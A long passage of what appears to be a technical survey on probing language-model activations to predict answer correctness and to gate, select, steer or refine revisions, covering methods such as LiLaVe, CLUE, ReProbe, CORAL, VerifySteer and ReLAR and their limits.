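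| What is predicted | Cases | Stated confidence | Other signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma's verdict, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.657 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer is right | 856 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

A classifier using the words and lengths of the question and answer predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of only 0.564, so the probe was not relying on simple features of the text. The probe's score for each answer had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The probe predicted very accurately which errors Gemma was about to flag. It could not detect the 68% of errors that Gemma would miss, because it was trained to predict the verdict.

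The last row of the table matters most for deciding whether to revise. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had flagged the original. Stated confidence and the other signals barely predicted which changes would succeed. The probe did somewhat better, but its AUROC of 0.614 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.679, compared with 0.575 for the other signals.

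Two variants gave higher AUROCs, but on easier predictions. In the first, Gemma judged and replaced GPT-4o's wrong answers, and the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly by itself, so the probe mainly had to identify the questions Gemma could answer. In the second, Gemma classified the relation between two sentences, and the probe's AUROC was 0.862. The correct label was "neutral" in every case analysed, so the probe only had to predict whether Gemma would switch to "neutral".

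### What patching adds

A probe shows that activations are associated with a verdict, but not that they help produce it. To test whether they do, Kumaran and colleagues used activation patching, which involves corrupting a model's input and then restoring the original activations at a single place in the model.

The researchers first replaced the numbers representing the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so Gemma had no information about which answer it was judging. They measured how well it separated right from wrong answers using d′, a statistic that is 0 when there is no separation. The replacement lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break, at layer 30 of 62, raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring those at the answer's last token, at layer 15, recovered almost all of the loss.

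Probes could also read the coming verdict from the activations at two later positions in the prompt, but restoring those activations recovered nothing. A probe can therefore find information at a position where the model does not use it.

The researchers also tried the reverse, leaving the input intact and replacing activations at one position with an average. This had no effect at the line break, but at the answer's last token it severely disrupted error detection in the early and middle layers. When they replaced activations at both positions at layer 27, d′ fell to 0.31, compared with 0.82 when they replaced only those at the answer token. The line break therefore holds enough information to determine the verdict, but the model can do without it because the answer's last token holds much of the same information.

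These experiments provide stronger evidence than a correlation would that the signal can affect Gemma's behaviour. But the behaviour they test is Gemma's verdict, and restoring the signal also restores the verdict's mistakes.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can have a high AUROC without any information about the individual answer. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of which work, and ten for a hard problem, one of which works. A probe that only identifies the problem, scoring every program for the easy one 0.9 and every program for the hard one 0.1, has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 programs. Within either problem, its AUROC is 0.5, because every program gets the same score.

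*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) shows that a probe can help predict whether a model's program will be correct before the model writes it. Qwen3 4B attempted 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic challenges, and its first program passed the tests on 40% of them. A probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted whether that program would pass with an AUROC of 0.881.

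Prompt length alone gave 0.657, since longer problems tend to be harder. Di Cicco still obtained 0.842 after removing the part of each activation that length could predict linearly. Most of the signal therefore comes from something other than length, but that could still be difficulty, which length measures only roughly. The study also aimed to find a pattern in the activations that accompanies successful repair, but only 20 of the 266 failed programs ever recovered, which was too few to find one.

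Campos and colleagues separated the two kinds of information directly. They had two models write up to ten programs per problem and measured AUROC both across all programs and among programs for the same problem. The figures below are averages over Python, C++ and Java.

| Where the probe reads activations | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss-20b, all programs | gpt-oss-20b, same problem |
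|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| When asked for a verdict on the code | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, reading activations after the code was written improved the overall AUROC by only 0.004, so nearly all of the probe's apparent skill came from recognising which problems the model could solve. The activations of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss contained much more information about the individual program. Among programs for the same problem, the AUROC was 0.781, but it fell to 0.623 when the test programs were in a different programming language from the training programs.

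A probe that measures a problem's difficulty rather than an answer's correctness can indicate which problems need extra attempts or a full test run. But it gives the same score to the first draft and every revision, so it can't be used to choose between them or to tell whether the latest one is good enough to stop.

Question-only probes can also predict whether a model will answer factual questions correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from before the model began to answer trivia questions. Across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted whether answers would be correct on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' own stated predictions.

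Such a probe might detect something private to the model, such as whether it has stored a particular fact, or it might detect features of the question that would make it hard for any model. To separate these explanations, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes to predict one model's success from another model's activations on the same question. On mathematics, the other models' activations predicted success as well as the model's own. On factual questions, this was true for two of the three models.

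But the models were right or wrong on the same questions about 75% to 80% of the time, so one model's success also helps to predict another's. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but still none on mathematics. This suggests that models have some private information about which facts they can recall, though it contributes little to the overall signal.

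Probes that read activations after an answer can detect more than how hard the question is. Kumaran and colleagues estimated how reliably Gemma could answer each question by sampling 20 answers and counting the right ones. When they added the probe score to this estimate and several other signals, the AUROC for predicting whether Gemma's second answer would be right rose from 0.915 to 0.934.

### Correctness and the model's opinion of it

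A model usually rates its right answers as more likely to be correct than its wrong ones, so a probe trained to detect correctness may instead learn to detect the model's own judgement. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this with cases where the model's judgement conflicts with the answer's actual correctness. In one illustration, a model wrongly gives 197 for 14 × 14, then assigns a probability of 0.86 to its answer being correct.

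Lu had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, with eight answers to each question. Lu took one right and one wrong answer to each question, asked the model to judge whether each was correct, and kept the pairs on which it gave confident verdicts. To find a "correctness direction", Lu subtracted the average activations over wrong answers from the average over right ones, without using the verdicts. Lu then tested each model's mathematics direction on the film questions and its film direction on the mathematics problems, making eight tests in all.

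In all eight tests, a wrong answer that the model endorsed scored higher than a right answer that it rejected between 57% and 87% of the time. If the direction measured correctness, the right answers should have scored higher. When Lu separated the direction into a part associated with correctness and a part associated with the verdict, only the verdict part transferred reliably between the two subjects.

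Activations may still contain a separate record of correctness, because these conflict cases are a selected minority and a simple difference between averages may miss information that a fully trained classifier would find. But the result shows that high probe scores on ordinary data cannot establish that such a record exists, since the model's belief and correctness agree on most ordinary answers. A probe that follows the model's belief will mark as correct the same confident errors that the model accepts when it reviews its own work.

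Part of a model's activations can control its verdict without reliably revealing whether that verdict is right. Campos and colleagues searched for a small part of the activations that would carry over the model's verdict on code when copied from one example into another. On some layers of gpt-oss, the swap produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But when the programming language changed, a probe on that part predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58, no better than a probe on a randomly chosen part of the same size. On Qwen3-Coder, however, the technique raised AUROC in new languages to 0.728, from 0.668 for an ordinary probe.

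Experiments that try to change whether code is correct by steering a model's activations have had mixed results. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that steering along a single direction can make code more or less likely to be correct in two models of up to 7 billion parameters. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied six diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly filling in a partly masked text. Probes separated working from failing programs, and tests with small changes to the code's meaning suggested that they were not merely detecting style. But adding the probe's direction did not reliably improve the code, while steering the opposite way made it worse. The probes also did not consistently perform better than the models'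 ordinary confidence.

In this literature, "the model knows" can mean several things. The probing results support the weakest meaning, that researchers with correct-answer labels can extract information related to correctness from the model's activations. In some experiments, the model also uses related information to judge its answer. Neither finding shows that the model has a reliable but unreported verdict on every answer.

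### Transfer to new tasks

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the signal of correctness in a model's activations was strongest at the tokens containing the exact answer, such as a name within a longer sentence. In some cases the activations pointed to the right answer even though the model consistently wrote a wrong one. But probes trained on one dataset often did poorly on another, which suggested that there was no universal signal of truth.

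Later tests show a similar pattern. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH, 0.04 below a probe trained on MATH. On AIME, its AUROC fell to 0.69 and its calibration error rose to 0.25. On logic puzzles, its AUROC was 0.56, close to guessing. Transfer was better in the other direction, with a probe trained on the logic puzzles scoring 0.77 on GSM8K.

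A probe can be poorly calibrated on a new kind of problem even when it still ranks right answers above wrong ones. The probe trained on logic puzzles had an AUROC of 0.81 on AIME, slightly higher than that of the probe trained on AIME problems, but its calibration error was 0.31. If a loop stopped whenever the score passed 0.9, that threshold would no longer correspond to the same chance that the answer was right.

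In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested the same probing method much more widely. They collected 347,496 pieces of reasoning from six models, trained probes on ten datasets, and tested them on six others covering mathematics, medicine, law, finance and general reasoning. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.598 and a calibration error of 0.197. Asking the models to state their confidence gave a similar AUROC (0.603) but a larger calibration error (0.279).

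On new subjects, more elaborate classifiers that used activations from the whole reasoning process reached an AUROC of at most 0.659. A text classifier that read only the words of the reasoning reached 0.672, so the best use of activations was no better than reading what the model had written. All the AUROC figures are low enough that a gate based on these classifiers would miss many errors or flag many right answers.

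For code, how well a probe transfers to another benchmark depends on what it is meant to predict. Campos and colleagues trained some probes on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that use software libraries. When predicting whether a program worked, the Qwen3-Coder probe scored 0.656, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench. When predicting whether the model's own verdict was right, the gpt-oss probe fell from 0.829 to 0.478, slightly worse than guessing.

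Part of the reason may be that difficulty looks similar in both collections, while the model's mistakes in judging code look different. Kumaran and colleagues' results also suggest that the most useful signals are the most task-specific. A probe for Gemma's verdicts scored 0.934 on trivia when trained on the sentence task, but only 0.587 on the sentence task when trained on trivia. Probes for whether a changed answer would be right scored close to chance in both directions, at 0.477 and 0.547.

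### Signals that need no correctness labels

Some methods replace the labelled answers used to fit a probe with an assumption about how correctness should appear in a model's outputs or activations.

The simplest method is to ask the model whether an answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "Yes". This assumes that the model is less certain when it is wrong. In experiments by Campos and colleagues, this probability predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's programs worked with an AUROC of about 0.76, and changing the programming language made almost no difference. The best trained method scored 0.81 on a new language. For gpt-oss, no trained method was significantly better than this probability once the language changed. Correctness probes should therefore always be compared with this baseline, which needs no labels.

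EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced in *INSIDE* (2024), has the model write several answers and measures how widely their activations are spread. It relies on models producing similar solutions to problems they can solve, so it fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In tests by Campos and colleagues, its AUROC for predicting which problems a model would usually solve was 0.504 on LiveCodeBench and 0.658 on BigCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder, and 0.660 and 0.518 for gpt-oss. Because EigenScore gives one score per problem, it cannot select the best answer.

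*Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026) describes a method that compares a new question's activations with those from a set of answerable questions, on the assumption that questions the model cannot answer will lie further away. This worked for mathematical prompts but not for factual ones. The method requires no examples of failure, but someone still has to supply questions known to be answerable.

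Chain-of-embedding, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), scores an answer by how the model's activations change from layer to layer, without training a classifier. It averages the activations over the answer's tokens to get one vector per layer, then combines the distances and angles between consecutive vectors into the score. The method assumes that these changes differ between right and wrong answers, and that they differ in the same direction on new tasks. Checking that assumption on a particular task still requires some labelled answers.

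Contrast-consistent search relies on logic instead of shape. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each yes/no question, they created two versions of the text, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". They adjusted the activations so that a probe could not simply detect the final word, then fitted the probe to minimise

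[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

The first term of the loss is zero when the probabilities the probe assigns to a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term keeps the probe from achieving this by answering 0.5 every time. Neither term uses the correct answer. On average, the resulting probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. However, a probe that reverses every answer has the same loss, so the method still needs a way to determine whether a high output means "true" or "false".

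The more serious objection is that properties other than truth can also meet these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions can do so. For example, a probe could output 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ on every question about sport, and the reverse on every other question. Both terms of the loss would be zero, although the probe would contain no information about the answers.

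The method therefore assumes that truth is the easiest such property to find in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding one of two irrelevant words, "Banana" or "Shed", at random to film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. The probe often learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive. The training loss did not reveal this failure, and the researchers could identify it only because they knew the correct answers.

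## Intervention studies: using activations to decide when and how to revise

The early-stopping experiment by Zhang and colleagues used a probe's score only to save computation. Other systems use activations to make answers more accurate, and the simplest use a score to decide whether to revise an answer.

### Revising only the answers a probe doubts

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) introduces LiLaVe, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B. It reads the activations at the last 16 tokens of an answer in five of the model's 32 layers, which gives 80 vectors. A set of decision trees uses each vector to estimate the probability that the answer is right, and the answer's score is the average of the 80 estimates. The researchers trained one probe per benchmark on about 5,000 answers to 1,000 questions, labelling each response by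 comparing its final answer with an answer key.

On benchmarks ranging from linear equations with one unknown to competition mathematics, LiLaVe's AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.93, compared with 0.60 to 0.79 for the model's stated confidence. A separate language model that other researchers had trained on more than 250,000 examples to judge solutions scored 0.75 to 0.90.

In "conditional self-correction", the model answers once and revises only if the score is below a threshold. Piotrowski and colleagues tested this on four sets of problems. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points compared with never revising. Revising only the low-scoring answers was clearly more accurate than never revising on the linear equations and a harder version of the school arithmetic problems, and slightly more accurate on the other two sets.

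The comparison is biased against always revising, because the correction prompt told the model that its solution contained mistakes and its answer was incorrect, even when the answer was right. In Zhang's experiments, neutral wording did the least damage. A 15-point loss means at least 15% of all answers went from right to wrong, and the prompt probably caused some of those changes.

Never revising is the better baseline, but comparisons with it depend on how the threshold was chosen. The best threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across problem sets, and Piotrowski and colleagues chose it from the same curves they used to report the results. A threshold of zero is the same as never revising, so the best point on such a curve cannot be worse than that baseline, even if the scores are random. The larger gains are still convincing, but the two small ones are weak evidence. The researchers acknowledge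 that users would have to tune the threshold for their own data, which requires more labelled answers.

In "conditional majority voting", the system keeps the first answer if it scores high. If it scores low, the model writes up to 256 new answers instead of revising the first, and the system picks the most common one. On linear equations and school arithmetic, this was more accurate than voting on every question when the total number of answers was limited. It is also less risky than revision, because a correct answer that the probe scores low can still win the vote.

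The scoring itself takes very little compute. Once the activations were available, a laptop scored 1,319 answers in about 3.4 seconds, whereas a language-model verifier took almost 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

Using the probe on types of problems it was not trained on is riskier. A probe trained on school arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.87 on linear equations, but one trained on competition mathematics scored 0.53 on linear equations. That is nearly random, so by the gate formula this probe could not turn a loss from revision into a gain.

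A probe can score an answer using the activations of a model that did not write it. Piotrowski and colleagues fed answers from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, into Llama and scored them from Llama's activations. The AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.94, compared with 0.78 to 0.96 using Phi's own activations. A system could therefore gate the output of a model that returns only text. The result also suggests that most of the signal comes from the problem and the written solution rather than from information found only inside the model that wrote it.

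### Choosing among complete solutions

Selecting among several answers to the same question requires a score that ranks them. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes one from averages alone. For each solution by a reasoning model, it subtracts the activations at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, in every layer. This removes some of what is specific to the question and leaves the change during the reasoning, Δh.

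They then average Δh over 10,000 right solutions to get V₊ and over 10,000 wrong ones to get V₋. The distance from a new solution to either average is

d(Δh, V) = (1/L) Σ ‖Δhₗ − Vₗ‖,

where L is the number of layers and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. CLUE accepts a solution if it is closer to V₊ than to V₋. To rank solutions, it uses only the distance to V₊, with the closest first.

Liang and colleagues tested the ranking on 64 solutions to each problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

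| Model and test | Average single solution | Vote among all 64 | CLUE's first choice | Vote among CLUE's top 16 | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| Polaris 4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
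| Polaris 4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Polaris 4B, GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek 8B, GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the largest gain over voting, from 56.7% to 70.0%, is four problems. The other AIME gains are at most two problems. For the DeepSeek model, ranking solutions by the confidence in their token probabilities did as well as CLUE on AIME and nearly as well on GPQA, but it did worse than CLUE on the two weaker models.

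CLUE's first choice is also less reliable than a vote among its top choices. On GPQA, its first choice for Polaris was correct less often than an average solution. Piotrowski and colleagues found the same weakness in LiLaVe: with many candidates, picking the highest-scoring answer was less accurate than an ordinary majority vote, and a vote weighted by the scores was the most accurate. They suspect that a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a wrong answer that the probe scores highly.

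Liang and colleagues call CLUE training-free because it only computes averages. It still needs 20,000 solutions, which they labelled by checking final answers against known correct answers. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the later published version, limits the method to tasks with a reliable signal of success or failure.

Results on questions from physics, law, finance and the humanities support that limit. GPT-4o labelled the solutions using the reference answers, and the researchers computed new averages for these subjects. CLUE then classified 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions and 59.2% of Polaris's correctly, compared with 54.0% and 48.1% for GPT-4o without the reference answers. But always choosing the more common verdict would have been correct for about 68% of Nemotron's solutions and 56% of Polaris's.

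### Choosing among reasoning steps

A system can also select while a solution is still in progress. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters to read a frozen model's activations and estimate whether each reasoning step is right. The usual tool for this is a process reward model, a separate language model that is trained to score steps and typically has 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

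Ni and colleagues trained the probes on about 32,000 solutions to 10,800 mathematics problems. In one version, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 labelled each step as right or wrong. In the other, the model being probed labelled its own steps, and the resulting probes were about as good. Ni and colleagues describe this second version as needing no human labels or verifiable final answers. However, the labelling model was given the ground-truth answer to each problem in both versions, so the method removed the need for a human to find the faulty steps but still required correct answers.

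In mathematics, the probes found wrong steps about as well as the best process reward models. They did better than those models in planning and general knowledge, although they were trained only on mathematical problems. Ni and colleagues also had Qwen3 8B write ten solutions per problem, or five for planning tasks, and used step scores to choose one. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 59.8% for a single solution, 61.5% with the best process reward model, 62.8% with the best probe, and 72.1% if a correct solution was always chosen when there was one. The best probe therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

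Beam search uses the scores earlier, to choose among partial solutions. The system keeps five partial solutions, writes five possible next steps for each, and continues with the five highest-scoring of the 25. Average accuracy over seven of the datasets rose from 67.6% for a single solution to between 70.0% and 76.6%, depending on the version of the probe. The best process reward model reached 71.6%. With the best version of the probe, accuracy on formal mathematical statements rose from 74.1% to 95.6%, but accuracy on MATH fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. No version of the probe matched the accuracy of a single ordinary solution on MATH.

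These results came from short solutions with one step per line. Ni and colleagues also tested Qwen3 1.7B in its native reasoning mode, counting each sentence as a step. Using the probe to choose among ten solutions raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 60.6%. Choosing by the probabilities the model assigned to each solution's tokens, which requires no probe or labels, also gave 60.6%.

### Correcting the probabilities of given answers

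For multiple-choice questions, a probe can adjust the model's preference among the options directly. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, ran the model once for each option and averaged the activations over the option's tokens. If the model gives option j the probability pⱼ, the probe predicts the error in that probability,

rⱼ = yⱼ − pⱼ,

where yⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The system shifts the predicted errors so that they add up to zero, adds them to the original probabilities, replaces any negative result with zero and rescales the total to 1.

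Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the probe predicts errors of −0.3, +0.3, 0 and 0. Adding these gives corrected probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, so the system now picks the second option. Miao and colleagues describe this as steering, but it reads the activations without changing them and adjusts only the output probabilities.

Miao and colleagues trained one probe on 10,000 questions about everyday situations and reading passages, using the correct answers as labels. Without retraining, the probe raised accuracy on four other benchmarks by an average of 14% and roughly halved the calibration error, across three models of about 7 billion parameters. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 63.1% to 73.5% on school science questions, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 49.8% to 65.4% on another science set. They report that the correction adds about 20 milliseconds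 per question.

This is better transfer than most correctness probes achieve. However, the baseline was weak because the models chose among options without writing out their reasoning first. Some of the gain might disappear if they could reason. The method also needs a list of options, which tasks like writing an essay or an explanation don't provide.

### Making a verifier stricter or more lenient

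Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, changed the activations of a verifier, a model that checks other models' solutions. The verifier comments on each step in a separate paragraph, then names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. It can be too lenient and miss errors, or too strict and reject correct work.

To build a "strict" steering vector, the researchers had the verifier check 500 faulty solutions 16 times each. They kept those where some checks found the error and others passed the whole solution. They then took the activations at the paragraph break just before the comment on the faulty step:

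d = average before correct rejections − average before mistaken acceptances.

Both averages come from the same solutions, so the difference should mostly reflect the coming verdict rather than the mathematics. A "lenient" vector, built from 500 correct solutions, points from mistaken rejection to correct acceptance. When the verifier checks a new solution, the system replaces the activations h at each paragraph break with

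h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αd)/‖h + αd‖,

where α sets the strength. Dividing and multiplying by the lengths changes the direction of h but not its size.

On one set of mathematics problems, the strict vector reduced Qwen3 8B's missed errors by up to 33%, and the lenient vector reduced its false alarms by up to 57%. In one example, steering changed the verifier's written critique as well as its verdict. A solution had wrongly simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. Without steering, the verifier repeated the step and accepted it. With the strict vector, it redid the sum and found x + 59.

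The same strict vector makes the verifier reject more correct solutions. These false alarms do more harm when few answers are wrong, so how strict a refinement loop should be depends on how often its answers are right. Zhou and colleagues summarise the two rates with F1, their harmonic mean, which does not account for that frequency. The verifier with the best F1 may therefore not be the best one for deciding when to revise.

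The full method, VerifySteer, tries to soften the trade-off by using a probe to estimate from the problem and solution whether the solution is right. The system applies the strict vector if the solution is probably wrong, the lenient one if it is probably right, and neither in between. It also skips any paragraph break where the activations already point in the chosen direction. The table shows results on Hard2Verify, a set of competition-level problems where people marked the first error. FARE-20B is a model that other researchers trained specifically to judge solutions.

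| Verifier and method | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 | Trillions of operations per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, one check | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 | 70 |
| Qwen3 8B, vote of eight checks | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2 | 545 |
| Qwen3 8B, VerifySteer | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 | 78 |
| FARE-20B, one check | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 | 8 |
| FARE-20B, vote of eight checks | 28.3% | 87.3% | 42.7 | 62 |
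| FARE-20B, VerifySteer | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 | 10 |

Voting made the verifiers accept more correct work but hardly helped them find errors, which suggests they miss the same errors every time. Steering did help them find errors, and with FARE-20B it also made the verifier accept more correct work. But the best verifier still failed to locate the error in more than 60% of the faulty solutions. On the easier ProcessBench, VerifySteer raised Qwen3 8B's F1 from 69.9 to 72.3, about the same as voting over four checks, with a quarter of the compute.

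Some of those ProcessBench results may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used one part of the benchmark to choose which layers to steer and set different steering strengths for its easier and harder parts. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from steering, because the probe that picks the vector already estimates whether the solution is right, and the main comparisons do not include a system that combines that estimate with the unsteered verdict.

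VerifySteer does not change the verifier's weights, but it still needs labels. For ProcessBench, its probe was trained on 7,152 labelled solutions. An automatic pipeline produced these labels by combining several process reward models, so the labels can contain those models' mistakes.

### Refining activations before any text exists

ReLAR, which Hsu and Yao (2026), in *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, introduced, replaces written drafts with changes to activations. The model reads the prompt, and a small network compresses its last-layer activations into a summary of 256 numbers. One controller uses the summary to choose between zero and three refinement steps. At each step, a second controller picks a direction v and a size α, and the system updates the activations and then the summary:

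hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + αₜvₜ.

After the last step, the system blends the final summary with the original activations. The model writes its answer from the result, without first drafting an answer or writing a critique that it could misread. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the steering direction depends on the prompt.

The controllers learn from a reward for each step,

rₜ = log p(y* | x, hₜ₊₁) − log p(y* | x, hₜ) − 0.02,

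where x is the prompt, y* is the reference output and 0.02 is a charge for computation. If a step doubles the probability of the reference text, the first two terms contribute log 2, or about 0.69. Training also adjusts the language model's weights to make the reference text more likely.

This takes more supervision than a right-or-wrong label because the reward requires the complete text of a good answer. That text is a single word for a yes/no question, but for a story it is just one of many good stories that could follow the prompt, and the reward rises as the model becomes more likely to write that particular one.

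The fairest test compares ReLAR with ordinary training on the same data. With Gemma 2B, a small Google model, accuracy on questions about medical abstracts was 58.1% after ordinary training and 77.7% with ReLAR. On GSM8K, the figures were 48.5% and 68.5%. ReLAR took 0.14 seconds per medical question, while written step-by-step reasoning took 9.09 seconds and scored 64.7%. When Hsu and Yao let ReLAR vary the number of steps but not the direction, it still scored 76.7% on the medical questions, although its score on a measure that gives equal weight to rare answers was much lower.

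The evidence on open-ended writing is much weaker. Hsu and Yao tested ReLAR on CommonGen, where the model writes a sentence from a list of words, and WritingPrompts, where it writes a story. They scored the outputs by similarity to reference texts. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore compares word meanings using another model's activations. On WritingPrompts, ReLAR scored 11.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, and the next best model scored 9.3. Their BERTScores were 0.878 and 0.871.

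Both measures reward similarity to the reference story, so a dull story that echoed it would outscore a good one with a different plot. No person or LLM judge assessed the quality of the writing. The comparison models had no extra training for these tasks, and the reported results do not include a model with ordinary training on the same stories. ReLAR may therefore have scored higher only because it had learned to write more like the references.

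### From a score to a change

All six methods work without a label for the new question, but each one depends on labels or reference texts during development.

| Method | What the activations are used for | What its developers needed | Main cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiLaVe | Deciding whether to revise or vote | Checked final answers | One answer, plus a revision or more answers if the score is low |
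| CLUE | Ranking complete solutions | Checked final answers | Writing 64 solutions |
| ReProbe | Ranking solutions or steps | Step labels from a model shown the answer | Ten solutions, or up to 25 versions of each step |
| CORAL | Choosing among given options | The right options | One pass per option |
| VerifySteer | Adjusting a verifier's strictness | Automatic labels for solutions and steps | About one check |
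| ReLAR | Changing the model's state before it writes | Complete reference outputs | Slightly more than one answer |

The evidence is strongest for gating and selection, the two tasks that require only a score. On problems like those in its training data, a probe can identify many doubtful answers with very little extra computation. Selection also raised accuracy, but often only slightly more than a plain vote did.

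Diagnosis is harder to replace, because a score explains an error no better than a label does. Scoring each step also shows where the error is, and knowing the location helped PaLM 2 correct its answers in experiments by Tyen and colleagues. But beam search only discards the doubtful step and tries another, without identifying what was wrong with it.

VerifySteer comes closest to diagnosing errors, because its steered verifier generates an explanation of the errors it finds. That explanation still comes from the language model, and steering cannot add knowledge the model lacks. ReLAR makes a change without giving an explanation that a person could check. A model still has to write the correction for a missing fact or a weak argument, even if a probe then selects the best of several attempts.

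## Judged evaluations: refining open-ended writing with critiques and rubrics

An essay has no answer key, so correction and corruption rates depend on who judges the revised essays. The same judge may also grade an unchanged essay differently the second time, which looks like a correction if the grade goes from fail to pass and a corruption if it goes from pass to fail.

Suppose a share q of drafts is good, and the judge passes a share a of the good drafts and a share b of the bad ones. The pass rate is then

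qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose a fraction q of drafts are good, and the judge passes a fraction a of the good drafts and b of the bad ones. If revision changes only q, the pass rate changes by (a − b) times the change in q. An imperfect judge then understates an improvement, but still gets its direction right as long as a is larger than b. The more serious problem arises when revision changes b. With q = 0.4, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the judge passes 48% of drafts. If revision makes bad drafts more appealing to the judge without making them good, raising b to 0.5, the pass rate rises to 66% although q hasn't changed. This can easily happen when the writer revises in response to the judge's own feedback.

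Researchers can measure a judge's errors by withholding known answers from it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had several models judge the same 1,920 programs without reference solutions, then compared their verdicts with unit test results. Changing one word in the instructions moved the Llama and Mistral judges from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. Checking a judge against human labels on a small sample can be misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 code repositories agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those repositories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

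Qualities of a text that can be checked, such as the word counts and required phrases that Jiang and colleagues tested, are easier to measure. A bilingual reader can also check whether a translation keeps the meaning of its source. But whether an essay has a distinctive voice is a matter of taste.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) reported early gains on open-ended tasks such as writing dialogue replies and acronyms. But a reader's preference for a revision over a first draft does not show what improved, or whether the critique was responsible. The reader might have liked a second attempt written without any critique just as much.

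### Scores that rise without better writing

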